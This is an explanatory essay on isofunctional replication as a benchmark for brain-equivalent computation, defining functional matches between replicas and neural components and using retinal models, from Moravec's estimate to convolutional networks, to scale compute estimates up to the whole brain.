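# Isofunctional replication as a benchmark for human-equivalent computation

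## What it means to match a component's function

Isofunctional replication means building an artificial part that gives the same outputs as a biological part for the same inputs. The biological part, or component, may be a single nerve cell, a circuit, a region of the brain or even the whole brain. The artificial part, or replica, may be a chip or a program. Some engineers build replicas to repair damaged nervous systems, and some scientists build them to test theories. Others are interested in replicas because they want to know how much computer hardware would equal a human brain.

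"As powerful as a brain" has no agreed unit. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, surveyed published estimates and found them expressed in synaptic operations, bits, "calculations" and FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second, meaning arithmetic on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation). The simplest family of estimates runs from about $10^{12}$ to $10^{17}$ of these assorted units per second. Even with an agreed unit, the comparison would need a specified task. Carlsmith gives the example of asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to an old steel bridge, which has no answer until someone says what the bricks have to do. Researchers can specify the task for a component whose function they understand. If a chip does the work of the retina, the chip's computing speed gives a figure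 for the retina, though extrapolating from there to the whole brain is a large step.

Neurons are the main signalling cells of a nervous system, and a human brain has about 86 billion of them. A neuron receives signals on branching extensions called dendrites, and each signal slightly raises or lowers the voltage across the cell's membrane. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the cell fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre called the axon to the synapses, where the cell meets others. At a synapse, the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and change the voltage of the next cell. Modellers often represent the size of that change as a single number, the synaptic weight, which changes over time with the activity of the two cells.

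The word "isofunctional" is rare in English-language work on brains and computers. An early use, though not necessarily the first, is in Novik's (1967) *Кибернетика и вопросы методологии* ("Cybernetics and Questions of Methodology"). Novik used "isofunctionalism" to generalise the mathematical idea of isomorphism, or sameness of structure, to cases where a model and its original are alike in function. He wrote that such models are based on how outputs depend on inputs and ignore the system's internal causes and material. His example was a water tap, a neuron and a diode, which all work, approximately, on the all-or-nothing principle. By that standard a tap is a replica of a neuron, so the term means little until someone specifies which inputs count and how close the outputs have to be.

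### Inputs, outputs and tolerance

The interface of a component is the full set of routes by which signals enter and leave it. The test domain is the set of inputs over which someone claims a match, and the tolerance is how far the outputs may differ before the match fails. A replica then matches a component over a test domain, a time span and a tolerance if, for every input history in the domain, the distributions of outputs over that span differ by no more than the tolerance. In symbols:

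$$d\big(P_C(\cdot \mid x),\; P_R(\cdot \mid x)\big) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in D$$

Here $x$ is an input history, a record of everything that enters through the interface during the time span, and $D$ is the test domain. $P_C(\cdot \mid x)$ is the distribution of output records that the component would give if experimenters could play it $x$ repeatedly from the same starting condition. $P_R(\cdot \mid x)$ is the corresponding distribution for the replica, $d$ measures the distance between two distributions, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. A common choice for $d$ is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If a neuron responds to a flash with a single spike on 60 per cent of trials and its replica on 65 per cent, and both stay silent on the other trials, the distance is 0.05.

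A component's function has to be defined over histories of input, because its output can depend on earlier inputs as well as the current one. Consider a component with two internal states, A and B, and one input line, on which a pulse either arrives or fails to arrive once a second. A pulse that arrives in state A makes the component fire and moves it to B. A pulse that arrives in B produces no output and moves it back to A. If it starts in A, the component fires on the first pulse, the third, the fifth and so on. A memoryless lookup table has one row for "pulse" and one for "no pulse", so it gives the same output for every pulse and is wrong on half of them. Replacing the output in the "pulse" row with a coin toss would match only the average firing rate, with one chance in 1,024 of producing the right sequence over ten pulses. A single bit of memory is enough for a perfect match. A table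 with a row for every possible history would also match perfectly, but it would need more than $10^{18}$ rows to cover one minute of input. Carlsmith sets giant lookup tables aside for this reason, as a case of unrealistically abundant memory.

Distributions are needed because biological parts are noisy. Suppose that a pulse in state A now produces a spike on only 70 per cent of trials, and moves the component to B either way. No replica can match every trial, because the component itself responds differently from one trial to the next. The best guess for any single pulse is "spike", which is right 70 per cent of the time. That figure is the noise ceiling, the best score any model can reach given the component's variation between trials. A model that scores 65 per cent is therefore nearly perfect here, although the same score would be mediocre if the ceiling were 100.

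A device can predict single trials as well as possible and still have the wrong output distribution. If the original fires at random on 70 per cent of identical pulses, a device that always fires agrees with it on 70 per cent of trials, which is the highest rate possible. A faithful replica, which also fires at random on 70 per cent of the pulses, agrees with it on only 58 per cent ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). The distributions must also cover whole output records, because two components can fire equally often in each millisecond and still behave differently. For example, one component might fire in both of two successive milliseconds or in neither, with equal probability, while another fires independently in each with probability one half.

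Real synapses may behave more like a noisy component than a lookup table. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, Marblestone, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, suggested that a synapse could be a fairly complicated finite state machine with dozens of states. Its effect on the next cell might depend on recent spikes, ion concentrations and which neuromodulators are present (chemicals that change how neurons respond, often across many cells at once). He expected each of these mechanisms to be somewhat random, and took that as one reason to doubt that a synapse computes anything very elaborate.

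Each term in the definition leaves room for an overstated claim. A replica with wires only for spikes has an incomplete interface if the component also responds to neuromodulators, to gases such as nitric oxide that diffuse between cells, to direct electrical junctions or to the electric fields of its neighbours, and a test that holds all of these constant will not reveal the omission. A replica with fixed synaptic weights may match a neuron for a second but diverge from it over a week, as the neuron's synapses change. Nobody can test a component on every input history in an interesting test domain, so a published match normally rests on a sample and an assumption about the rest. Even the sample was poor for single neurons when Carlsmith wrote, because experimenters could not stimulate all of a neuron's synapses at once and results from cells in a dish did not always carry over to a living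 brain.

Tolerance is the hardest term to set, and setting it requires knowing what the component is for, which the formula doesn't include. For example, someone has to decide whether a spike that arrives two milliseconds late is an error. Eve Marder, one of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted, told him that you have to know what a circuit is doing to know which details matter, and that nobody knows this for most parts of the brain.

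### Same outputs, same task, same organisation, same causes

Saying that a machine "does the same thing" as a piece of brain can mean that it gives the same outputs, performs the same task, has the same internal organisation or works by the same physical causes. Arguments about brain-equivalent hardware often shift between these meanings.

Robotics has a published definition that looks at first like sameness of outputs. Zhang and Shell (2024), in *An abstract theory of sensor eventification*, treat a device as a finite set of states that reads a stream of observations one symbol at a time and gives one output per symbol. Write $L(F)$ for the set of input strings that a device $F$ can process, and $C(F,s)$ for the set of outputs it may give after the string $s$. A second device $F'$ "output simulates" $F$ when

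$$L(F) \subseteq L(F') \quad \text{and} \quad C(F',s) \subseteq C(F,s) \ \text{ for every } s \in L(F).$$

The substitute must handle every input stream that the original handles, and it may never give an output that the original could not have given. Because the states carry memory, the definition covers outputs that depend on earlier inputs. But the substitute need not be able to give every output the original could, and the definition ignores how probable each output is. For example, the noisy toy component may fire or stay silent on its first pulse and always stays silent on its second, so a device that never fires would output simulate it perfectly. By the same definition, a dead neuron would count as a substitute for a live one.

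This suits Zhang and Shell's theory, where the original serves as a specification and any acceptable output will do. But it makes output simulation closer to performing the same task than to producing the same outputs. Carlsmith defines task performance as implementing a specified type of relationship between inputs and outputs, and his examples allow many different outputs: reading a description of a hard software problem and producing code that solves it within an hour, or reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* as well as an average referee within a week. Two programmers who solve the same problem will write different code. The concept of human-equivalent hardware, which with the right software could do what a human brain does at the same speed, concerns tasks in this sense. A replica that also reproduces the component's quirks, jitter and characteristic mistakes does more than the concept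 requires, and may need more hardware.

Brinz (2026), in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, uses Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape, to argue that internal organisation also matters. A one-tape machine might correspond state for state to a two-tape machine. In his view, it still does not duplicate the two-tape machine, because a model of two-tape computation requires two separate tapes, whatever they are made of.

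Brinz's general distinction between duplication and simulation depends on whether the physical causes are the same. He defines both relative to a scientific model, by which he means a mathematical structure plus an interpretation that links its variables to measurable properties and its rules to causal processes. A system simulates a target if its measurable properties map onto the mathematical states of the model. It duplicates the target only if those properties are isomorphic to the states, are the same properties specified in the model, and are governed by the causal processes specified there. His example is a simple grid model of a forest fire, in which a burning tree ignites its neighbours. A laptop that runs the model simulates the fire with charged and uncharged capacitors. Students who light and remove candles on a chessboard according to the rules have real burning objects, but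 their own decisions spread the fire. Matches placed close enough to ignite one another duplicate the fire.

Isofunctional replication requires only that the outputs match, so it fits neither of Brinz's categories exactly. A program can simulate a model of a neuron flawlessly and still fail to match the neuron if the model left something out. A replica can also match the neuron even if none of its internal states correspond to anything in the cell. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, whom Brinz quotes, objects to a thought experiment about gradual neuron replacement on the grounds that a perfect input-output equivalent of a neuron would have to be "something more like a duplicate". Her claim becomes much more plausible as the interface includes more chemical routes and the tolerance shrinks, because a part that must absorb and release the right molecules has to contain some of the right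 chemistry.

Outputs are a practical standard because people can check them. Carlsmith describes an exercise in which Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, every part of which they could observe and manipulate. They found interesting structure but could not get a meaningful description of how the chip processes information from these methods. If full access to a simple chip does not reveal its organisation, a benchmark that depended on knowing the brain's organisation would have to wait a long time. However, matching outputs leaves some questions open. Carlsmith excludes consciousness and personal identity from task performance, insofar as they consist in something other than a relation between inputs and outputs, and a match in the sense defined here excludes them too.

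### What a hardware benchmark has to state

A functional match becomes a hardware benchmark when it is reported with the computing resources it required. With invented numbers, an adequate report might state that a chip matches a particular patch of retina on daylight films of up to ten seconds, with a total variation distance of at most 0.05 between their distributions of spike counts in ten-millisecond bins. It would add that the chip performs so many operations per second with so much memory, answers within so many milliseconds and draws so many watts. The component, test domain and tolerance are needed to specify what the chip matched, and the resource figures are incomplete without memory, delay and energy.

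Carlsmith focuses mainly on operations per second, which he acknowledges is a limitation. His estimates assume that every other resource is available in whatever amount the operations need, and he warns against using them to infer which actual computers could do the job. A program may also use extra operations to make up for a shortage of another resource. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he didn't have enough memory to store all the synaptic weights, about 10,000 terabytes. His program instead regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step, which added to its operation count. Marblestone similarly told Open Philanthropy that the brain stores long-term memories in the same place it computes, whereas a conventional machine may use many extra operations to find, address and update what it has stored.

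A replacement that produces the right outputs can still fail to match a component's function if it is too slow or uses too much energy. The Scientist's *Building a Silicon Brain* (2019) describes a simulation on roughly the human scale, by Dharmendra Modha of IBM, that used 1.5 million processors and 1.5 petabytes of memory and ran 1,500 times slower than the brain. Modha estimated that running it at the brain's speed would have taken 12 gigawatts, whereas the brain uses about 20 watts. Slow outputs are useless to a prosthesis, and hardware that produces them doesn't meet the definition of human-equivalent. A strict energy limit might also change which materials can pass. *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026) treats it as an open question how closely hardware must resemble the brain to equal its combination of robustness, adaptability and energy efficiency, and says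 the answer could involve living cells.

A replica and its component seldom use the same physical signals, so someone has to specify a translation between them, and the computation in that translation is easy to overlook. Brinz reproduces recordings from a 1991 silicon neuron beside recordings from a cortical neuron. The two traces look alike when the silicon neuron's is drawn on a scale ten times coarser, with one volt corresponding to the cortical neuron's hundred millivolts. Rescaling a signal like this is not a problem, but an elaborate decoder between electrode and chip may perform part of the component's function. If it does, we should count its operations as part of the replica's computation.

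### Enough hardware and the least hardware

Suppose a replica passes using $b$ operations per second. Then $b$ is enough for that component, over that domain and to that tolerance. If $b_{\min}$ is the smallest budget on which any system could pass, then $b_{\min} \le b$, but we can't infer from the replica's success how much smaller $b_{\min}$ might be. In Carlsmith's bridge analogy, someone can work out that 100,000 bricks are enough to do what the old bridge does without deriving the theoretical limits of bridge-building.

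Repeated failure with smaller replicas does not establish the minimum hardware needed. The hardware may have been too small, or nobody may have found the right program for it, and only a proof covering every possible program would distinguish the two. Marblestone raised this doubt about a finding that an artificial network needs a certain number of layers to copy a detailed model of a neuron, asking how exhaustively the researchers had searched for a smaller network. He also suggested that counting the brain's neurons and synapses could overstate the computation a skill requires, because many of them might be there to help the brain learn, and the finished skill might run on far less. A replica that matches an adult component over a short time span could then need much less computation than one that must also match its learning over years.

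Paul Christiano, an adviser to Carlsmith's project, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If so, the brain's resources are close to the minimum any machine would need for those tasks. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim, and a successful replica would not be evidence for it.

"Enough" computation also means enough to run the right software once somebody has it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about $10^{10}$ operations to classify a picture but took about $10^{19}$ to train, a billion times as many. Knowing how much computation a replica needs to run is therefore little help in forecasting when anyone will be able to produce one, or to produce a mind.

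Estimates of the whole brain's computation use two main methods. The mechanistic method counts the brain's parts and the operations needed to model each. In a typical estimate from 1989, Ralph Merkle multiplied roughly $10^{15}$ synapses by ten impulses a second to get $10^{16}$ synaptic operations a second. The total then depends on how many FLOPs each operation takes. Marblestone's low-end figure is one FLOP for each spike that reaches a synapse, for the single addition that updates the next cell's voltage, and his high-end figure is about 100, so the totals differ a hundredfold. The functional method starts with the computation used by a replica that already does the work of some component, as Hans Moravec did with the retina, and multiplies it by the size of the brain relative to that component. If the replica matches the component well enough, there is no need to decide which of the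 component's biological details matter. The estimate therefore depends on how good the match is and how closely the rest of the brain resembles the component. Carlsmith gives functional estimates less weight than mechanistic ones because he was unsure how much computation a full replica of the retina or the visual cortex would take, what the visual cortex is doing, and how far the retina resembles anything else in the brain.

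## The retina, and scaling up from it to the brain

The retina is a paper-thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its photoreceptors turn light into electrical signals and pass them to bipolar cells, which pass them on to ganglion cells. Horizontal and amacrine cells carry signals sideways between these pathways. The ganglion cells send spikes to the brain along the optic nerve, which contains about a million axons.

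The retina has an unusually simple interface. Light goes in, spikes come out, and very little seems to travel back from the brain. Meister (2025) notes in *The Standard Model of the Retina* that experimenters can keep a retina working in a dish, where electrodes and drugs can reach its cells. They can also control its whole input, down to single photoreceptors, by projecting patterns of light onto it. If any part of the brain can be used to estimate how much computing power matches a given amount of nerve tissue, the retina is the obvious candidate.

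### Moravec's calculation

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, noticed that robot vision programs already did something like the retina's work. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, treats each fibre of the optic nerve as reporting on one patch of the image, where it detects either an edge (a difference in brightness across space) or motion (a difference over time). A robot vision program took about 100 computer instructions to make one such detection. A million detections therefore take 100 million instructions, and repeating them ten times a second takes 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). Moravec took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, and multiplied:

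$$\underbrace{100}_{\text{instructions}} \times \underbrace{10^6}_{\text{detections}} \times \underbrace{10}_{\text{per second}} \times \underbrace{10^5}_{\text{volume ratio}} = 10^{14}\ \text{instructions per second}$$

Moravec's estimate for the brain is therefore 100 million MIPS. The hundred instructions in his calculation come from his experience with robots, and he does not compare a program's outputs with recordings from ganglion cells. Ten images a second is roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate images, but Carlsmith points out that Moravec had acknowledged in 1988 that people can still see flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. A replica that has to report flicker might need five times as many operations.

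The volume ratio matters much more. Moravec also gave neuron counts, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain. Scaling by their ratio of 1,000 gives a million MIPS, a hundredth of his answer. This assumes that the average neuron in the brain does as much computation as one in the retina, ten instructions per second, whereas his answer of 100 million MIPS gives it 1,000. In Carlsmith's summary, Moravec's defence was that neurons in the retina are small and densely packed by the brain's standards, and that smaller neurons need not change how much energy and material a piece of brain requires. On that view, the same amount of tissue does the same amount of work however many cells it contains. Anders Sandberg, who studies the prospects for whole brain emulation, objected that the tissues differ too much in structure for their volumes to be comparable, and preferred to count neurons.

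Moravec also seems to have underestimated the size of the retina. He described it as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which is at most 0.05 cubic centimetres, and his brain-to-retina ratio of 100,000 implies only 0.015. But an adult eyeball is about 24 millimetres across and the retina lines more than half of the inside, so its area must be roughly 10 square centimetres. Carlsmith cites the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's figures of 25 square centimetres for the area and 0.16 millimetres for the average thickness. That area can't be right, since the whole surface of a sphere 24 millimetres across is about 18 square centimetres. With an area of 10, the retina's volume is 0.16 cubic centimetres at Sarpeshkar's thickness and 0.5 at Moravec's. The brain is then about 3,000 to 9,000 times as large as the retina, and Moravec's method gives 3 to 9 million MIPS.

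This correction removes most of the dispute over how to scale. On Moravec's figures, the retina has a hundred times as many neurons per cubic centimetre as the brain. With a retina of realistic size, the difference is only three- to ninefold. It shrinks further if we leave out the photoreceptors, which make up most of the retina's cells. Stephen Baccus, a neurobiologist at Stanford, estimates that the retina has roughly 95 million rods, 5 million cones and 10 million other cells (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus*, 2020). The ratio of the brain's 86 billion neurons to those 10 million cells is about 9,000. Volume and neuron count both give a ratio in the thousands.

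Moravec's consistency check fails after the correction. He supposed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about a byte, for a total of 100 million megabytes. Computers of many generations had offered roughly one megabyte per MIPS, so this total seemed to fit his estimate of 100 million MIPS. If the processing figure drops to between 3 and 9 million MIPS, the brain has 11 to 33 megabytes per MIPS. The check was weak anyway, since Moravec himself mentioned machines with very different ratios, such as time-lapse security cameras, which store a lot and compute little.

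Ralph Merkle's 1989 estimate used what Carlsmith describes as a broadly similar method, so it adds little independent support. The futurist Ray Kurzweil tried to apply the functional method to every region of the brain. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (Rathi, 2022) reports his totals from 2005. Kurzweil multiplied $10^{16}$ synaptic events per second by 1,000 calculations each to get $10^{19}$ calculations per second for a full emulation. But he thought $10^{16}$ calculations per second would be enough to match the function of all the brain's regions, because models of regions need far less computation than their neurons and synapses seem to imply.

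The thousandfold saving in computation depends on how well the regional models match the brain regions they simulate. One of Rathi's examples is Lloyd Watts's simulation of auditory processing, which could attend to one speaker among several. However, its speech recognition and speaker identification were at an introductory level, and it did not combine its different representations of sound. Human hearing does all of this well, so the computation used by Watts's model is not a measure of what matching the human auditory system would require.

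### What the retina computes

Moravec's budget covers edges and motion, but recordings from the frog's optic nerve suggested a longer list as early as 1959. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) recounts that the experimenters found fibres that responded to local variation in brightness, the shape of boundaries, motion and dimming, along with a rare type that responded to absolute darkness. The experimenters limited their interpretation to frogs, and physiologists have since found many more computations in other retinas.

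Meister estimates that there are about 40 types of ganglion cell, each at the end of its own circuit, though estimates for humans are lower, at around 20. Some types fire when an object moves differently from its background but not when the whole scene shifts, as it does whenever the eye moves. Others respond more strongly to a surface that approaches than to one that recedes. Still others fire near the leading edge of a moving object, which compensates for the delay in the photoreceptors. Carlsmith adds that retinas can signal the absence of an expected stimulus and suppress vision during rapid eye movements. A program that detects only edges and motion would leave out many of these functions.

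The omissions don't necessarily make Moravec's budget hopelessly small, because one simple kind of circuit can produce most of these behaviours. In what Meister calls the standard model, each bipolar cell filters the recent pattern of light, and a ganglion cell adds up the results after a nonlinear step. In simplified form,

$$B_i(t) = \sum_{x,\tau} K_i(x,\tau)\, S(x,\,t-\tau), \qquad G(t) = \sum_i w_i\, N\big(B_i(t)\big)$$

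$S(x,t)$ is the brightness at point $x$ and time $t$, and $K_i$ is the filter of bipolar cell $i$, which weights the light at each point and each recent moment. $B_i$ is that cell's signal, $w_i$ is the strength of its connection to the ganglion cell, and $G$ is the ganglion cell's firing rate. $N$ passes positive signals and blocks negative ones.

Without $N$, the circuit reduces to a single linear filter, which can do little beyond smoothing and differencing. Suppose a ganglion cell has two bipolar inputs of equal weight, and some light shifts from one input's area to the other's. One bipolar signal rises by 1 and the other falls by 1. If both reach the ganglion cell, they cancel and it does not respond. If $N$ blocks the negative signal, the ganglion cell receives 1 and fires. Y-cells in the cat's retina behave like this, firing whenever light moves within their area, even if the total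 stays the same. A fuller version of the model adds inhibition from amacrine cells, and with the right filters and weights it can also produce sensitivity to direction, approach and relative motion.

The extra behaviours come mainly from different parameters, so a replica can include them without a separate program for each. Carlsmith mentions an estimate by Sarpeshkar that assumes at least one multiplication for each of the retina's synapses, 12 times a second. With about a billion synapses, that gives roughly $10^{10}$ FLOP/s, ten times Moravec's figure. This estimate is also uncertain, because Carlsmith did not know where the synapse count came from.

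The retina's responses also change over time. Photoreceptors adjust their sensitivity enormously as the light changes, synapses strengthen and weaken with use, and neuromodulators change the electrical connections between cells. Meister says the relation between input and output can vary considerably over periods from tenths of a second to a day. A replica that matches a retina for ten seconds at noon may not match it at dusk. This probably adds more to the difficulty of building the model than to the computing power needed to run it. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019), he said that a model with three variables gets light adaptation about 80 per cent right, and that the main computational demand of a working retina would lie elsewhere.

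In the late 1980s, Carver Mead and Misha Mahowald at Caltech built part of the retina's circuit directly in silicon. A grid of resistors did the work of the horizontal cells, averaging the light over neighbouring pixels, and each pixel output its difference from that average. Kwabena Boahen later built silicon retinas whose outputs were spikes. These chips replicate part of the retina's function, but we can't read a figure in MIPS from them, because the physics of the circuit does the arithmetic. Carlsmith quotes Sarpeshkar's observation that an analogue circuit needs only a single wire to add two numbers, because the currents combine. An analogue chip is therefore better evidence about energy and size than about operations per second.

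### How closely network models match it

The best current replicas of the retina's outputs are artificial neural networks. Baccus and his colleagues use a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an entire image. They show a retina natural scenes, record spikes from a few dozen ganglion cells, and train the network to predict each cell's firing rate. Baccus told Open Philanthropy that the network's predictions correlated with a cell's responses 85 to 90 per cent as well as the cell's responses correlated with each other across trials. Carlsmith gives the published correlations, from salamander retinas, as just over 0.7 for the model and 0.8 for the cells. He also describes a network that Batty and colleagues trained on primate cells in 2017. It was recurrent, meaning that it carried information forward from one moment to the next, and it captured around 80 per cent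 of the variance that any model could have explained.

Judging a model against the correlation between repeated trials can make it look closer to perfect than it is. If the stimulus accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in a cell's responses and the rest is noise, two trials will correlate at 0.8, because both are noisy. A perfect prediction of the cell's average response has no noise, so it correlates with a single trial at $\sqrt{0.8}$, or about 0.89. A model could therefore match the cell's trial-to-trial correlation and still fall short of the real noise ceiling of 0.89. The size of the effect depends on how many trials the researchers averaged before making the comparison.

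Scores also vary greatly between cells. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) tests a retinal model on 36 cells, using a natural scene that was not in the training data. With each cell's response averaged over ten showings, the median correlation was 0.42, and only 16 cells exceeded 0.5. Correcting for noise in the recordings raised the median to 0.60 and the best cell to 0.89. The best cell is about as predictable as the earlier results suggest, but for the median cell the model explains only 36% of the variance that a perfect model would ($0.60^2 = 0.36$). The paper mainly traces how pathways inside a network interact, so a model built purely for prediction might do better.

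Other recent work has changed the form of the network. *Modeling Retinal Ganglion Cells with Neural Differential Equations* (2025) uses networks that describe a continuous process in time, and *Higher-Order Convolution Improves Neural Predictivity in the Retina* (2025) uses filters that can respond to combinations of inputs as well as to their sum. The differential-equation models were trained only on the static natural scenes in salamander recordings from the research behind Baccus's network. Better scores on such data do little to widen the test domain.

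The domain is narrow. Carlsmith notes that the networks he examined took black-and-white images of at most 50 by 50 pixels and did not include adaptation. Baccus told Open Philanthropy in 2020 that his lab had not really tested dim light or rapid changes between bright and dim. The lab also had not checked whether the network reproduced correlations between cells, which most researchers think carry information. A network could predict each cell's response well individually and still send the brain an unrealistic pattern across the optic nerve.

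A model's performance on one kind of image is also a poor guide to its performance on another. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (Virgili and Marre, 2025) explains that models with a single filter and a threshold can work for simple artificial stimuli but fail on natural scenes. Predicting responses to moving natural scenes seems to require networks with at least three layers. These networks have so many parameters that very different settings can fit the same recordings equally well, and some of those settings will predict the wrong responses to new images.

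One of Virgili and Marre's examples concerns ganglion cells that respond when a regular series of flashes stops, at about the time the next flash was due. Tanaka and colleagues found in 2019 that a deep network could predict this response. After examining the network's components, they hypothesized that several types of bipolar cell with different timing converge on the same ganglion cell. In 2024, Ebert and colleagues showed that the timing depends on an amacrine cell whose inhibitory synapses weaken with use. A replica is allowed to use a different mechanism from the original, so the network could still succeed as a replica. But if its mechanism is wrong, there is less reason to expect it to predict responses to untested sequences of flashes correctly.

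Specialists disagree about how much work remains. Meister writes that the study of the retina has reached "a remarkable state of completion", while Virgili and Marre consider our understanding of its responses to natural stimuli still limited. E.J. Chichilnisky, who is developing an artificial retina at Stanford, said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky* (2020) that researchers were not that close to reproducing the retina's code correctly. His lab had recorded about 50 billion spikes from some 500,000 ganglion cells, and he thought even this might not be enough, because showing a retina every possible stimulus would take lifetimes. Retinas also differ between species and between individual monkeys, and people's retinal codes may differ too. Baccus was more optimistic, and expected that fairly small networks like those he already used would probably be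 adequate when scaled up to the whole retina.

I suspect these researchers disagree less about the retina than about what counts as a match. The standard model explains a phenomenon if somebody can find parameters that produce it, whereas a replica needs parameters for each cell that work on every image in the domain. Chichilnisky had in mind matching every spike in every condition, and he too thought an adequate model possible. Nobody can yet say which errors matter. Chichilnisky pointed out that a person might be unable to notice some of a model's inaccuracies. Baccus gave Open Philanthropy the opposite example of a model that misses a tiger hiding in the bushes, an error that might barely affect its correlation with the retina.

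### What retinal implants match

An implant that took over the retina's job would seem to be the best test of a replica. Meister told Open Philanthropy in 2019 that 30 years of effort had met with very little success. People with the implants were still functionally blind, and could not tell letters apart unless a letter filled their whole visual field. He thought the obstacle was delivering the signals, not computing them. Existing electrodes stimulated many optic nerve fibres at once, engineers did not know in advance which types of ganglion cell those fibres came from, and the devices could not get data into the eye fast enough. People in the field generally agreed that, with a separate connection to each fibre, a computer could supply spike trains that would let the brain see.

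Some current research is therefore about the connection. *Learning Biophysical Models of Large-Scale Multineuronal Data to Enable Precise Neurostimulation* (2026) fits equations for the electrical currents in a neuron to recordings from 198 parasol cells, a common type of ganglion cell, in isolated macaque retinas. The models are meant to predict which cells will fire when electrodes deliver a given pattern of current. They reproduced the size of the cells' electrical signals more reliably than the signals' timing and width. Good predictions would help an implant produce the right spikes, but they would not determine which spikes are right for a given scene.

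The failure of an implant is thus weak evidence about whether its computer was powerful enough. Success can also be ambiguous, because some implants sit where the photoreceptors used to be and stimulate the surviving bipolar cells, so most of the processing still happens in the patient's own retina. If the patient can read with such a device, it has replaced the photoreceptors and perhaps little else. A device that drives the ganglion cells directly has to do the rest of the computation itself, using little energy. Chichilnisky told Open Philanthropy that large neural networks are a practical problem for implants because the hardware that runs them consumes a lot of power.

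### The cost of a better match

Baccus and his colleagues worked out how many operations their network needs. Each unit in its first layer looks at a square of 15 by 15 pixels over the last 40 frames, with one multiplication and one addition for each value, plus one operation for the threshold. The layer has 36 by 36 positions and eight sets of filters, so the cost of each 10-millisecond step is

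$$(40 \times 15 \times 15 \times 2 + 1) \times 36 \times 36 \times 8 \approx 1.87 \times 10^{8}\ \text{FLOPs}.$$

The other two layers add only about 10 million. At 100 steps a second, predicting a single ganglion cell takes about $2 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP/s, 20 times Moravec's estimate for the entire retina.

Predicting more ganglion cells in the same patch adds little computation, because they share the first two layers. Predicting 2,500 cells, one for each input pixel, raises the total to $2.24 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP/s, or about $10^7$ per cell. Carlsmith used this figure to estimate $10^{13}$ FLOP/s for a retina with a million ganglion cells, though he was unsure how many cells to assume per network. A typical experiment covers 5 to 15 cells. At ten cells per network, the estimate for the retina would be 200 times higher, about $2 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s, even though the model would fit equally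 well. For the recurrent network of Batty and colleagues, Carlsmith assumed one network per cell and got about $10^{14}$ FLOP/s.

The estimated computation needed to match the retina has therefore risen by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 since Moravec, partly because the newer models' task is harder. They predict spike trains, which Carlsmith notes is a different task from detecting edges and motion. They are also general-purpose networks, and their designers were trying to fit recordings and had little reason to minimise computation. Baccus expected that his network could probably be simpler if it included some of the nonlinear mechanisms found in real cells. So $10^{13}$ may be more than is needed to match the retina as closely as these networks do, though a complete match may need more than they provide.

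Carlsmith scaled all three figures up to the whole brain in several ways:

| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | From Moravec's $10^9$ calculations/s | From the convolutional network's $10^{13}$ FLOP/s | From the recurrent network's $10^{14}$ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | $4\times10^3$ to $10^5$ | $4\times10^{12}$ to $10^{14}$ | $4\times10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ | $4\times10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ |
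| Neurons | $10^3$ to $10^4$ | $10^{12}$ to $10^{13}$ | $10^{16}$ to $10^{17}$ | $10^{17}$ to $10^{18}$ |
| Synapses | $10^5$ to $10^6$ | $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ | $10^{18}$ to $10^{19}$ | $10^{19}$ to $10^{20}$ |
| Energy use | $4\times10^3$ | $4\times10^{12}$ | $4\times10^{16}$ | $4\times10^{17}$ |

The estimates run from $10^{12}$ to $10^{20}$, a factor of a hundred million. The highest value in the mass and volume row depends on Moravec's underestimate of the retina's size. Without it, volume, neuron count and energy use all give brain-to-retina ratios between about 1,000 and 10,000, and the convolutional network gives $10^{16}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s for the brain.

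Synapses are the exception, and they can't be dismissed, because combining inputs is most of what these models do. Meister was sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to put an upper limit on the difficulty of simulating the brain. He told Open Philanthropy that multiplying the number of synapses by the rate at which spikes reach them seemed roughly the right approach. However, that is a mechanistic estimate, which uses the retina only as evidence that simple models of neurons are good enough. Multiplying the convolutional network's compute by the ratio of synapses is more doubtful. Its $10^{13}$ FLOP/s works out at 10,000 FLOP/s for each of the retina's billion or so synapses, compared with the 12 that Sarpeshkar allowed, and there is no obvious reason to extend a model that needs so much computation to every synapse in the brain. Carlsmith treats the high figures from these networks as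 very weak evidence.

Scaling up by any of these ratios also means assuming that the rest of the brain is enough like the retina. Meister saw nothing particularly simple about the retina, which has around a hundred cell types and uses almost every known neurotransmitter. Chichilnisky thought it a reasonable starting point for predictions about the brain, and said that researchers tend to make the same discoveries elsewhere in the brain 20 to 40 years after making them in the retina. He expected the brain to be more plastic than the retina, though probably in degree rather than kind.

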